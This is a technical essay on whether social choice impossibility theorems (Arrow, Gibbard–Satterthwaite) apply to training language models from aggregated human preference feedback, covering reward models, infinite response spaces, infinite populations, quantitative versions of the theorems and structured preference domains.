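# Do impossibility theorems apply when the alternatives are open-ended generated text?

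## What do the theorems say, and what is an alternative when a model writes text?

Social choice theory studies methods for turning several people's preferences into one collective decision. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting can produce a cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The modern field began in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more alternatives meets a handful of conditions that seem modest. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that doesn't use chance either obeys a single voter or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. Teachers usually explain both results using candidates in an election, a short list that everybody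 can read before voting.

Companies that build large language models now face a version of the same problem. They ask many people which of a model's responses are better and use the answers to adjust one model that serves everybody. People disagree about responses, so the companies have to combine conflicting preferences, as voting rules do. But there is no fixed list of candidates, because a model can write any string of text and writes a new one for each request. Whether the theorems carry over depends on their exact wording and on what counts as an alternative.

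### Arrow's theorem

Suppose somebody asks a language model whether their city should close its centre to cars, and the model produces three responses. Response a is a paragraph in favour, b is a page covering both sides, and c is one line declining to take a view. Three annotators (the people whose judgments a company collects) rank them. Annotator 1 wants an opinion or, failing that, information, and ranks them abc, from best to worst. Annotator 2 wants neutrality and ranks them bca. Annotator 3 wants brevity and ranks them cab.

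Each of these rankings is coherent, but majority votes between pairs of responses form a Condorcet cycle, in which a beats b (annotators 1 and 3 against 2), b beats c (1 and 2 against 3), and c beats a (2 and 3 against 1). The group therefore has no Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats every other in a pairwise vote.

Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. His setting has a set X of alternatives and a finite number of people. Each person has a weak ordering of X, which is a ranking that covers every pair of alternatives, allows ties, and is transitive. Transitive means that someone who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. A profile is a list of rankings, one per person. A social welfare function f takes a profile and returns a collective ranking. The modern form of the theorem, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia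 of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), has five conditions.

*Unrestricted domain* requires f to return an output for every logically possible profile, including the awkward one above. Three alternatives have 13 weak orderings, so three annotators can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

*Social ordering* requires the output to be a weak ordering every time. Pairwise majority voting fails here, because a cycle is not a ranking.

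*Unanimity*, also known as the weak Pareto condition, requires that if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y. In the cyclic profile, the annotators don't all agree on any pair, so the condition doesn't constrain the ranking. If annotator 2 also preferred a to b, f would have to rank a above b.

*Nondictatorship* excludes any f with a dictator, a person whose every strict preference is kept in the collective ranking whatever the others prefer. A rule that always copies annotator 1's ranking would give abc here and meet all the other conditions.

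*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that the collective ranking of x and y depend only on how individuals rank x against y. In both the cyclic profile and the profile (bac, cab, bca), annotator 1 prefers a to c, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Only the position of b differs, so f must rank a and c the same way in both. Majority voting does this. A rule that awards 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place does not, because it ties a and c at three points each in the cyclic profile but gives a two points and c three in the other.

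Arrow's theorem is that if X has more than two members, no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions.

Suppose, as a special case, that f treats all annotators alike and all responses alike. By IIA, f must then settle every two-to-one split over a pair in the same way: for the majority, for the minority, or as a tie. Siding with the majority gives a cycle in the profile abc, bca, cab, and siding with the minority gives the same cycle reversed, so f must declare a tie. But in the profile abc, acb, bac, the annotators split two to one over a and b and over b and c, so f declares both pairs tied, and transitivity makes a and c tied as well. This violates unanimity, because all three annotators rank a above c. Arrow proved the same impossibility with a weaker assumption in place of equal treatment, that no annotator is a dictator.

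The word "unrestricted" applies to preferences, not to alternatives such as generated texts. The function f must handle any rankings of one given set X, and a domain can be unrestricted even when X has only two members. Arrow's framework takes the alternatives and the people as fixed. Strictly speaking, it does not cover a procedure used repeatedly with new candidates and new voters, such as a system that receives a new prompt every second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the theorem is still relevant, because if no good method exists for a single occasion, with its particular candidates and voters, then presumably none exists for repeated use.

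### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns a full collective ranking. Often people only need a winner, and a social choice function returns one alternative for each profile. Asking only for a winner does not by itself avoid Arrow's difficulty. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that a similar theorem holds for rules that return a single winner, or even a set of acceptable ones. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem adds a different difficulty, which concerns what people have reason to report.

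A social choice function is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, surjective if every alternative wins under some profile, and resolute if it always returns exactly one winner. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, teaches a version of the theorem in which every resolute, surjective and strategyproof social choice function for three or more alternatives is a dictatorship. The domain is again unrestricted.

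Suppose the response with the most first places wins, with ties broken alphabetically. If all the annotators report honestly, each response gets one first place, so a wins, although it is annotator 2's least favourite. If annotator 2 falsely reports c as her first choice, c wins with two first places. She prefers c to a, so she gains by reporting falsely.

Shah gives two examples of strategyproof rules in his lecture slides. One always picks a particular voter's favourite, which makes it dictatorial, and the other always picks the same alternative whatever anyone reports, so it is not surjective. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof and not dictatorial. Endriss also notes that the theorem does not cover rules that use randomness, which matters for language models because they pick their words partly by chance.

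### How companies train a model on human feedback

The method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this line of research by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes the standard version, which has four steps.

Developers start with a base model that already produces fluent text and sample two or more responses from it for a given prompt x. These responses are the menu for that prompt. Developers show annotators a pair from the menu and ask which response is better. They record each answer as the prompt, the preferred response, and the other response.

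Next they fit a reward model, a function r that gives any prompt and response a numerical score. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)]

The predicted share of comparisons that each response wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. The split is even when the scores are equal, and the higher-scoring response wins about 73 per cent of comparisons when it leads by 1 and about 88 per cent when it leads by 2. Developers choose the parameters of r that make the recorded answers most likely. Usually r is a large neural network, so fitting it to some responses also determines its scores for all the others.

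In the final step they adjust the language model itself. Seen as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, the model is a policy, π. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and KL is a standard measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the base model's. The constant β sets how hard the training pushes. In the ideal solution the probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β r). A lead of 1 in reward therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 5. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly.)

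Suppose the three annotators go through these steps, comparing all three pairs equally often, and each response can have any score. Then a beats b in two comparisons out of three, so under the Bradley–Terry formula a must score ln 2, or about 0.69, more than b. The same gap is needed between b and c, and between c and a. Adding the three gaps, a would have to score about 2.08 more than itself, which is impossible. No scores fit exactly, and the closest fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

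A numerical score orders everything it applies to, so the output is never a cycle, and Arrow's condition of social ordering holds by construction. But equal scores leave the relative frequencies of a, b and c as they were in the base model, and no annotator voted on those frequencies.

### What counts as an alternative

The alternatives in an election are usually clear, but what counts as an alternative for a language model is a modelling choice. Conitzer and colleagues discuss several options.

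The most familiar alternative is one response to one prompt, drawn from a small explicit menu. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) show in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that, for a fixed input, an AI system that takes people's stated preferences into account is a social choice function, with those people as its voters and the possible outputs as its candidates. On this reading, both theorems apply unchanged if the menu has at least three responses and people might rank them in any order. Neither applies to a menu of two. Annotators in RLHF usually see two responses at a time, but this does not exempt RLHF, because the developers then combine comparisons of different pairs into one scale, which is the step where the cycle above caused trouble.

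Every possible string could also count as an alternative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of length one hundred. Arrow's theorem needs more than two alternatives and sets no upper limit, so the number of strings alone does not rule it out. But people cannot be expected to rank them all. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that annotators could instead write the response they would most like to see. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the task may put hard limits on what the system can output, so that even a single person's favourite is unavailable. The rule is then not surjective over all strings, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still covers it, because one can restate the theorem for the set of responses that the rule does sometimes return, provided there are at least three.

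A language model, though, produces a distribution over strings rather than a single string, and one can treat that distribution, a lottery, as the alternative. Conitzer and colleagues see a fairness argument for this, since any single answer to a controversial question will leave out something that one side considers relevant. A rule that takes rankings of plain responses and returns a lottery is not a resolute social choice function, so other theorems apply to it. If people instead rank the lotteries themselves, Arrow's framework applies again with lotteries as the members of X, and the open question becomes which rankings of lotteries people could reasonably have. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a rule can choose one type of thing while people rank another. They also mention an intermediate option, in which a rule picks a small set of answers and the model presents them together.

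Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, prefer to define an alternative as a prompt–response pair, because developers want one reward function that can score any response to any prompt, even though annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Under this definition, the collective ranking places a response about cars in the city centre above or below a sonnet written for a different prompt, although no annotator has compared the two. A social welfare function in Arrow's sense would need such comparisons as input, so one can either treat each prompt as its own Arrow problem or assume something about how preferences on one prompt relate to preferences on another.

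The largest unit that could count as an alternative is a full setting of the model's parameters. Conitzer and colleagues call the set of all such settings conceptually intractable, and nobody can rank neural networks by looking at their weights. Yet a company that releases a single model to everyone does choose one such setting. If it had three finished versions and asked a panel to rank them after a week's use, it would be holding an ordinary election with three candidates. Both theorems would apply, no matter how many different texts each version could write.

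### Does Arrow's theorem limit this training?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argued that it does. His alternatives are trajectory segments, that is, stretches of conversation made up of prompts and responses in order. Each annotator has a private reward function and prefers the segment with the higher total, which guarantees a complete and transitive ranking. Mishra restates unanimity, IIA, transitivity and nondictatorship for segments, and from Arrow's theorem he concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model by RLHF while treating every annotator equally. He recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use. (His further claim, that RLHF cannot align a model with everybody at once, rests on a separate theorem of Amartya Sen's about individual rights.)

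Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions omits unrestricted domain, although the theorem depends on it, and his set-up does not quite guarantee it. If annotators add up rewards, then someone who prefers exchange p followed by q to exchange s followed by q must also prefer p followed by t to s followed by t, so some rankings of long segments are impossible. For segments of a single exchange, adding up rewards rules out no rankings, so the theorem does apply, but this needs to be stated.

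The word "unique" is an overstatement. Arrow proved that no rule meets all the conditions, but he proved nothing about how many reasonable rules remain when one condition is dropped. Many do, and they disagree with one another. In Mishra's own illustration, 30, 45 and 25 per cent of the annotators hold the rankings of the running example, in that order. Counting first places makes the second segment the winner, with 45 per cent. Eliminating the third segment and transferring its votes makes the first segment the winner, with 55 per cent. (Mishra's text swaps the two results.) Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters for which three well-known methods return three different collective rankings. Mishra's advice to disclose the rule is therefore sound, but more because the rules disagree than because of the impossibility.

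Dai and Fleisig cite Mishra's paper as applying social choice axioms directly to RLHF. They argue that established results need to be adjusted first because the two settings differ. Their comparison follows.

| | Social choice | Training from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Fixed and finite | A structured but infinite space, of which annotators see only samples |
| Input | A fixed set of voters, who often rank everything | Comparisons of a few responses each, from annotators who may not represent the population |
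| Output | One winner, or a set number of winners | A score for any alternative, including unseen ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or the welfare lost through the choice of winner | How well the scores, or the policy trained on them, do across all prompts and responses |

Most of the differences in the table do not keep Arrow's theorem from applying. The theorem does not require a finite set of alternatives. Sparse input does not avoid it either, because once it is settled which annotator judges which pair, the scores are still a function of the annotators' rankings, even though that function ignores most of the information in them. Producing scores instead of a winner brings the task closer to Arrow's setting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about winners, but Arrow's is about rankings, and a function that scores every alternative also ranks them. Only the "structured" entry could keep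 Arrow's theorem from applying, because structure in the responses may limit which preferences people have.

Dai and Fleisig show that the conditions need rewriting before anyone can say whether a reward model meets them. They separate two problems, generalising from the responses that annotators judged to new ones and aggregating the views of people who disagree, and note that RLHF research had dealt almost exclusively with generalisation. They argue that an axiom for this setting must apply to scores and must distinguish claims about the data from claims about all possible responses and people. For instance, their version of unanimity requires that if every member of the population would score one response above another by more than some margin ε, the collective score must do so too, even for responses nobody has seen yet. Some conditions no longer apply, such as the requirement that a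 rule produce no ties. They regard strategyproofness as less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a score.

Their treatment of Condorcet winners is harder to accept. They define the new condition by the population's average score rather than by how many people prefer one response to the other. Average scores cannot form a cycle. If each annotator in the running example gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, then a, b and c all average 1, and the cycle becomes a tie. But this requires assuming that a point on one person's scale is worth the same as a point on another's, which Arrow refused to do.

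Halpern and colleagues take the point about unseen items further. They say the learned preferences must generalise from judged responses to new responses, from the developers' chosen prompts to the prompts users actually send, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population. Classical social choice has no counterpart to the first two, since everyone votes on the candidates who might win. Each kind of generalisation also creates collective preferences that nobody expressed. Halpern and colleagues also note that the reward model is only an intermediate product. Users interact with the policy, which may not share the reward model's attractive properties, because optimisation can turn a small gap in score into a large gap in probability.

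The debate involves three questions, and Mishra's argument and Dai and Fleisig's reply partly address different ones. One is the mathematical question of whether the theorem formally applies to the setting, given what the alternatives are, which rankings people might have, and what the rule returns. It does apply when the alternatives are three sampled responses and people can rank them in any order.

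Whether Arrow's conditions are desirable in this setting is a matter of judgment, and Arrow himself described them as value judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple case in which one of them is out of place. When selfish people divide a pie, no rule needs to handle someone who prefers a smaller slice. A similar doubt applies to IIA for generated text, where a third response may be available only because the model happened to sample it.

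Whether the conclusion matters in practice is an empirical question. An impossibility theorem guarantees that the rule fails on some profile, but not how often such profiles occur. Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations on test inputs, and they note that even well-established voting rules satisfy some basic properties only most of the time. If the profiles behind a theorem are rare, the theorem can apply to a setting and have almost no practical effect. A problem can also remain when there is no formal violation. A reward model never outputs a cycle, yet the disagreement that produced the cycle is still there, and the base model determines how it is resolved.

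## Does an infinite set of possible responses weaken Arrow's theorem?

Adding more responses, even infinitely many, does not weaken Arrow's theorem, because no step of a standard proof involves more than three alternatives. Having infinitely many people does change the result, but not in a way that helps train a model.

### A proof by decisive groups

The proof is about groups that can determine how the collective ranking orders two responses. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever every member strictly prefers x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. It is almost decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever every member strictly prefers x to y and everyone else strictly prefers y to x. Le Breton and Weymark (2002) outline the argument in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, and the responses a, b and c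 from the car-free-centre example are enough to fill in the details. The proof starts from a rule that handles every profile and satisfies social ordering, unanimity and IIA.

A group that is almost decisive for one pair of alternatives is decisive for every pair. Suppose a group G is almost decisive for a over b. Take a profile in which G's members rank a above b and b above c, while everyone else ranks b above both a and c and orders a and c freely. The collective ranking puts a above b because G is almost decisive, and b above c because everybody prefers b to c. By transitivity, it puts a above c. By IIA, the position of b cannot affect this, so a comes out above c whenever G's members prefer a to c. G is therefore decisive for a over c. A similar profile, in which G's members rank c above a and a above b and everyone else puts a below both b and c, shows that G is decisive for c over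 b. Repeating these two steps shows that G is decisive for every pair. For instance, the first step extends G's decisiveness from a over b to a over e, and the second extends it from a over e to d over e.

Any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. To see this, we can split the group into two parts and suppose the first part ranks abc, the second ranks bca, and everyone outside the group ranks cab, which is the profile that produced the Condorcet cycle. The whole group prefers b to c, so the collective ranking puts b above c. If it also puts a above c, it agrees with the first part against everyone else, because nobody else prefers a to c. If it does not, then c is at least level with a, so b is above a, and the ranking agrees with the second part against everyone else, because nobody else prefers b to a. In both cases a smaller group is almost decisive for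 one pair and hence decisive for all pairs.

Unanimity makes the group of all annotators decisive. Shrinking this group repeatedly must end with a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

Each profile in this proof specifies how people rank three responses and doesn't restrict how they rank the others, so the proof works for three responses, a million or infinitely many. It does require that people could hold each of these rankings. Le Breton and Weymark point out that the necessary profiles may not exist when preferences have enough structure. Structure in preferences is therefore a more promising way to avoid Arrow's conclusion than the number of responses.

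### What an infinite set does change

If responses have a maximum length, the set is finite. With the same vocabulary as before and a limit of 1,000 word-pieces, the number of possible responses is 50,000 + 50,000² + … + 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Without a limit, the set of all finite strings is infinite but countable, meaning that one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. One way is to list the strings of length one in alphabetical order, then those of length two, and continue.

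An infinite set of responses may have no best one. Suppose every annotator prefers the longer of any two responses. Their rankings are complete, transitive and identical, so a social welfare function can copy them. But a rule that has to pick one winner always picks a response that everybody likes less than some longer one.

The training objective can fail in the same way. Suppose the base model writes a response of length L with probability 2⁻ᴸ, and the reward equals L. The ideal policy gives length L a weight of 2⁻ᴸ × exp(βL). If β is below ln 2 (about 0.69), these weights have a finite sum and can be rescaled into probabilities. If β is ln 2 or higher, the sum is infinite and there is no ideal policy, because for every policy there is a better one that writes longer responses. A length limit removes both problems.

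When there are infinitely many alternatives, a ranking may also have no numerical representation, but every complete and transitive ranking of strings has one. If we number the strings and score each string x by adding up 2⁻ⁿ for every string n that ranks below x, higher-ranked strings get higher scores. These scores define a reward function that represents the ranking, although a particular neural network may not be able to compute it.

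Lotteries are different, because probabilities can take uncountably many values. Suppose an annotator ranks lotteries over a harmful answer, a helpful answer and a refusal by preferring the lowest chance of harm, and uses the chance of a helpful answer only to break ties. If numerical scores represented her ranking, each chance of harm below 1 would need its own interval of scores, running from the least helpful lottery with that chance of harm to the most helpful. These intervals could not overlap, and each would contain a rational number. But there are only countably many rational numbers and uncountably many intervals, so no numerical score represents her ranking. Arrow's theorem still applies to her because it uses rankings, but a method that starts by fitting scores cannot represent her ranking exactly.

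The most practical difference is that developers have to infer nearly all of each annotator's ranking from a few comparisons. If they first extend each annotator's ranking to all responses and then combine the rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to the second step, unless the way they extend the rankings rules some out. If they instead pool the comparisons and fit one score, the collective order of two unseen responses depends on what annotators said about other responses. That order could reverse if annotators changed their minds about the other responses, even if nobody changed their view of the unseen pair. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so extrapolation avoids Arrow's conclusion only by giving up one of his conditions.

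### Infinitely many annotators

In the shrinking step, a finite group eventually shrinks to one person, but an infinite group may go on shrinking forever. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) recounts how Peter Fishburn used this in 1970 to prove that some social welfare function satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when there are infinitely many voters.

Such a rule classifies every group of people as large or small. For any group, either the group or its complement is large, but not both. Any group that contains a large group is also large, and the overlap of any two large groups is large. Mathematicians call the collection of large groups an ultrafilter. The rule ranks x above y when the people who prefer x to y form a large group.

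The overlap condition prevents cycles, but majorities don't satisfy it. In the running example, the majorities for a over b and for b over c overlap only in annotator 1, the only person who prefers a to c. In a finite population, all the large groups overlap in exactly one person, the dictator. In an infinite population, one can classify every finite group as small, and then nobody is a dictator.

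Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, showed that an infinite population does little to weaken Arrow's theorem. The decisive groups of any rule that satisfies unanimity and IIA form an ultrafilter, which means that if the population is divided into finitely many parts, exactly one part is decisive. In a continuous population, some decisive groups are therefore as small as one likes. If the population is divided into 1,000 equal parts, 0.1 per cent of the people can overrule the other 99.9 per cent. If it is divided into a million, the decisive group is one millionth of the population. Kirman and Sondermann called the limit of these shrinking groups an invisible dictator.

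Chichilnisky and Heal (1997), in *Social choice with infinite populations*, found much the same under different conditions, including continuity in place of IIA. They number the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and take the limit of their preferences as the social preference whenever that limit exists. Nobody is a dictator, because changing one person's preference does not change the limit. But the rule is a limit of dictatorial rules, and arbitrarily small groups can still impose their preferences. With a finite population, the social preference would be that of the last person on the list.

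Treating annotators as a random sample from a practically infinite population is ordinary statistical practice, but it does not avoid the theorem. The developer has only the sample's answers to combine, and the sample is finite, so Arrow's original theorem applies to any rule for combining them.

Knowing the whole population would not help either. A sample estimates the share of people who hold each ranking, but a rule of Fishburn's kind also depends on which people hold it. A rule that depends only on shares must treat the 1,000 equal parts alike, so either all of them are decisive or none is. Unanimity and IIA require exactly one to be decisive, so no rule based only on shares can satisfy both, however large the population.

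A computer also could not run a rule of Fishburn's kind in general. Eastaugh explains that proving the necessary ultrafilters exist requires adding an assumption, such as the axiom of choice, to the standard axioms of set theory. He also describes a result by Mihara about a society with one voter for each whole number and a coalition for every set of voters that a program can recognise. Any non-dictatorial rule for this society that met Arrow's other conditions could be used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is the halting problem that Alan Turing proved no program can solve.

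### Rules that rarely break the conditions

The failures that Arrow's theorem guarantees could be very rare. If 100 annotators rank three responses without ties, there are 6¹⁰⁰ possible profiles, or more than 10⁷⁷, and a rule that failed on one of them would never fail in practice. Mathematicians have therefore asked whether a rule that satisfies IIA could produce cycles so rarely that nobody would notice.

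Majority voting does not always produce a consistent ranking. If three annotators each choose one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, pairwise majorities form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 per cent. This share rises to about 8.8 per cent as the number of annotators grows.

Mossel (2009) showed in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* that this isn't limited to majority voting. He considers rules that satisfy IIA exactly, and annotators who choose their rankings independently and uniformly at random. Suppose that, for every pair x and y, the rule puts x above y with probability at least ε, and that it differs from each dictatorship with probability at least ε. (Dictatorships here include rules that always reverse one person's ranking.) The output then fails to be transitive with probability at least δ, which depends on ε but not on the number of annotators,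 so recruiting more annotators cannot eliminate these failures.

Mossel's bound, δ = exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C, is extremely small even for moderate ε. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised it to a constant times ε³ and showed that it could not be raised much further, though he describes his constant as extremely low. These results rule out a failure rate that shrinks towards zero as annotators are added, but they do not give a useful estimate of the rate for any particular rule.

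For k responses, Keller's bound is a constant times (ε/k²)³, so going from 3 responses to 100 divides it by about 1.4 billion. A very large set still offers no escape from the theorem, because the result for three responses applies to any three members of the set. On those three, the rule still satisfies IIA and cannot produce a cycle more often than it does on the whole set. A rule that hardly ever produces a cycle must therefore be close, on every three responses, to a dictatorship or to a rule that fixes part of the order in advance.

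Rules that ignore people are a real exception. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, gives an example for sorting objects into categories and notes that the same issue arises for rankings. Suppose a developer fixes the ranking abc in advance and reverses a pair only if every annotator disagrees with it. This rule satisfies unanimity and IIA, and it has no dictator. A cycle requires every annotator to prefer c to a, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ when n annotators choose at random. With 20 annotators, the rule produces a cycle in fewer than one in a million profiles. It comes very close to meeting all of Arrow's conditions, but only because the annotators almost never change the developer's ranking.

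Real annotators do not choose rankings at random. Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, prove a more general result that covers any distribution of rankings, provided that every ranking has some chance of occurring and that annotators are independent. The bound is much weaker, however, and involves a tower of repeated exponentials. The result also has a different meaning when annotators mostly agree, because a rule can then be close to constant without being flawed. If 99 per cent of annotators hold the ranking abc, majority voting returns abc almost every time and hardly ever produces a cycle. It counts as close to a constant rule only because annotators keep giving it the same ranking.

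*Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Falik and Friedgut, 2012) always requires a proper ranking and relaxes independence instead. Its version of independence says that the collective position of each response depends only on the positions annotators give it. If a rule's violation rates, summed over annotators and responses, total at most ε, then the rule is within roughly m⁸ε of a constant rule or one that depends on a single annotator, where m is the number of responses. For ten responses, m⁸ is 100 million, so the bound is informative only when violations are extremely rare.

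Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, take a more empirical approach and score how closely a voting rule satisfies IIA and unanimity on a given profile. For IIA, they remove each candidate in turn, run the rule again, and count how many pairs of remaining candidates change order. A score of 1 means that no pair changes order, and 0 means that every removal reverses the whole order. For unanimity, they find the pair of candidates on which the smallest share of voters, M, agrees with the collective ranking. The score is M/(1 − M) when M is below one half, and 1 otherwise.

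In the cyclic profile, for example, the Borda rule (the points rule from the discussion of IIA) ties all three responses, and breaking the ties alphabetically gives abc. Removing a or c changes nothing, but removing b puts c above a, so one of a possible three pairs changes and the IIA score is 2/3. Only one annotator in three agrees with placing a above c, so the unanimity score is 1/2.

Sana and colleagues computed both scores for 1,070 Scottish local elections, and Borda most often scored highest on each. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, Borda scored 0.93 for IIA and 1.00 for unanimity, while counting first choices scored 0.80 and 0.44. The unanimity score of 0.44 means that, for one pair of candidates, only about 31 per cent of voters agreed with the collective order. In elections with more candidates, rankings were more stable when one candidate dropped out, but they went against more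 of the voters' pairwise preferences.

Sana and colleagues suggest using such scores for AI systems too, in response to Mishra's pessimism about RLHF. Their "quantitative Arrow's theorem" restates the exact theorem in terms of the scores, so it does not limit how well a non-dictatorial rule can do on typical profiles. A developer could calculate both scores for a menu of eight sampled responses, but the IIA score only tests the effect of removing one of them. It does not test the effect of adding a ninth response, which a language model can always generate.

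## Are preferences over text structured enough to escape Arrow's theorem?

Arrow's theorem assumes that people might rank the alternatives in any order. If some rankings never occur, a social welfare function has fewer profiles to handle, and one that satisfies Arrow's other conditions may exist. Preferences over text have some structure, since hardly anybody who wants an answer would rank a string of random characters first. But structure helps only if it excludes the rankings that make cycles possible.

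### Responses that differ only in length

Suppose a model answers one prompt with three responses of 50, 200 and 800 words that differ only in length. An annotator's preferences are single-peaked if she has a favourite length and, of two responses on the same side of it, prefers the closer one. She can rank a response that is too short and one that is too long in either order. Four of the six strict rankings of these responses are single-peaked. The other two are not, whatever her favourite length, because they put the 200-word response last.

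Majority voting cannot produce a cycle here. Anyone who prefers the short response to the medium one has a favourite length below 200 words, so she also prefers medium to long, and therefore short to long. If a majority prefers short to medium, at least as large a majority prefers short to long. This rules out a cycle in which short beats medium, medium beats long, and long beats short. The same argument, starting from people who prefer long to medium, rules out the reverse cycle.

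Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of people, majority voting always gives a complete and transitive ranking. It also satisfies unanimity and IIA, and it has no dictator, so all of Arrow's conditions hold except unrestricted domain. The winner is the median favourite. If five annotators' favourite lengths are 40, 60, 150, 300 and 900 words, a response of 150 words beats one of any other length. (Medians also give people no reason to misreport their favourites.)

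With an even number of annotators, ties can make majority preference intransitive. If one annotator ranks the responses short, medium, long and another ranks them medium, long, short, then short ties with both of the others, but medium beats long. Le Breton and Weymark describe a fix that adds "phantom" voters, whose single-peaked rankings the designer chooses in advance. There is one fewer phantom than there are annotators, so the total is odd and the phantoms cannot overrule the annotators when they all agree.

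The proof of Arrow's theorem fails on this domain because it needs the profile abc, bca, cab, which the domain excludes. Each response comes last in one of those rankings, so somebody must rank the response of middle length last. In the car-free-centre example, the order by length is c (one line), a (a paragraph), b (a page). Annotator 2 ranks a last because she cares about neutrality rather than length, and one person who judges by a different quality is enough to bring the cycle back.

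### Why the escape rarely survives a second dimension

A free triple is a set of three alternatives that people might rank in any order, including ties. Arrow's theorem applies to every free triple, so a rule that satisfies IIA and unanimity must have a local dictator for each one, a person whose strict preferences determine how the rule ranks those three alternatives.

In *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979) extended Arrow's theorem to restricted domains. If two free triples share a pair of alternatives, they must have the same local dictator, because two people cannot both dictate the ranking of that pair. All the triples in a chain of overlapping free triples therefore have the same dictator. A domain is saturating if it has at least two pairs that people can rank in more than one way and such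 chains connect all of those pairs. When everyone has the same saturating set of possible rankings, any rule that satisfies IIA and unanimity is a dictatorship.

Partial agreement does not prevent dictatorship. Suppose we add a string of random characters to a free triple and everyone ranks it last. This restricts the domain heavily, but any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions still lets one person dictate the order of the other three. Nor does it help much if people agree about what makes a response good. Kalai and colleagues showed that Arrow's conditions are still inconsistent when everybody wants more of each of three or more public goods and people differ only over how much of one they would give up for another. Accuracy, clarity and warmth could take the place of the public goods if responses could vary continuously in all three.

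Political scientists often use Euclidean preferences, in which each person has an ideal point and prefers alternatives closer to it. In one dimension, these preferences are single-peaked. In two dimensions, such as length and formality, any three responses that are not on one line lie on a circle. An annotator whose ideal point is the centre of that circle is indifferent between all three, and moving her ideal point slightly in a suitable direction can produce any strict ranking of them. The three responses are therefore a free triple, provided that people can have ideal points around that centre.

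Border proved in 1984 that Arrow's conditions are inconsistent for Euclidean preferences in an unbounded space of two or more dimensions. *Social choice with analytic preferences* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) reached the same conclusion for spaces where no coordinate can be negative, as with a word count, and Ehlers and Storcken covered bounded spaces as well. These results are stronger than the finding that majority voting tends to be unstable in several dimensions, because they apply to every rule that satisfies IIA and unanimity. However, strengthened conditions on choices, rather than rankings, are consistent when every menu is a continuous region.

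### Annotators whose utility is linear in an embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a prompt and response. Many theoretical studies assume that an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of these numbers:

uᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is the embedding and θᵢ is the list of annotator i's weights. Ge and colleagues introduced this as the linear social choice model in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). It seems to restrict preferences severely. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Utility can only rise or fall along the line, so only two of the six strict rankings are possible. They also note that most rankings are unavailable whenever there are more than d + 1 responses, where d is the number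 of dimensions.

If the three embeddings do not lie on one line, however, all six rankings are possible. The differences φ(a) − φ(b) and φ(b) − φ(c) then point along different lines, so we can choose θ to make a's lead over b and b's lead over c any two numbers we like. (A negative lead means the first response is behind.) The following leads produce the six rankings.

| Ranking | Lead of a over b | Lead of b over c |
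|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 1 |
| acb | 2 | −1 |
| bac | −1 | 2 |
| bca | −2 | 1 |
| cab | 1 | −2 |
| cba | −1 | −1 |

Choosing zeros where necessary gives the rankings with ties, so the three responses are a free triple. On a single line, the second lead is always a fixed multiple of the first, so most of the rankings in the table cannot occur.

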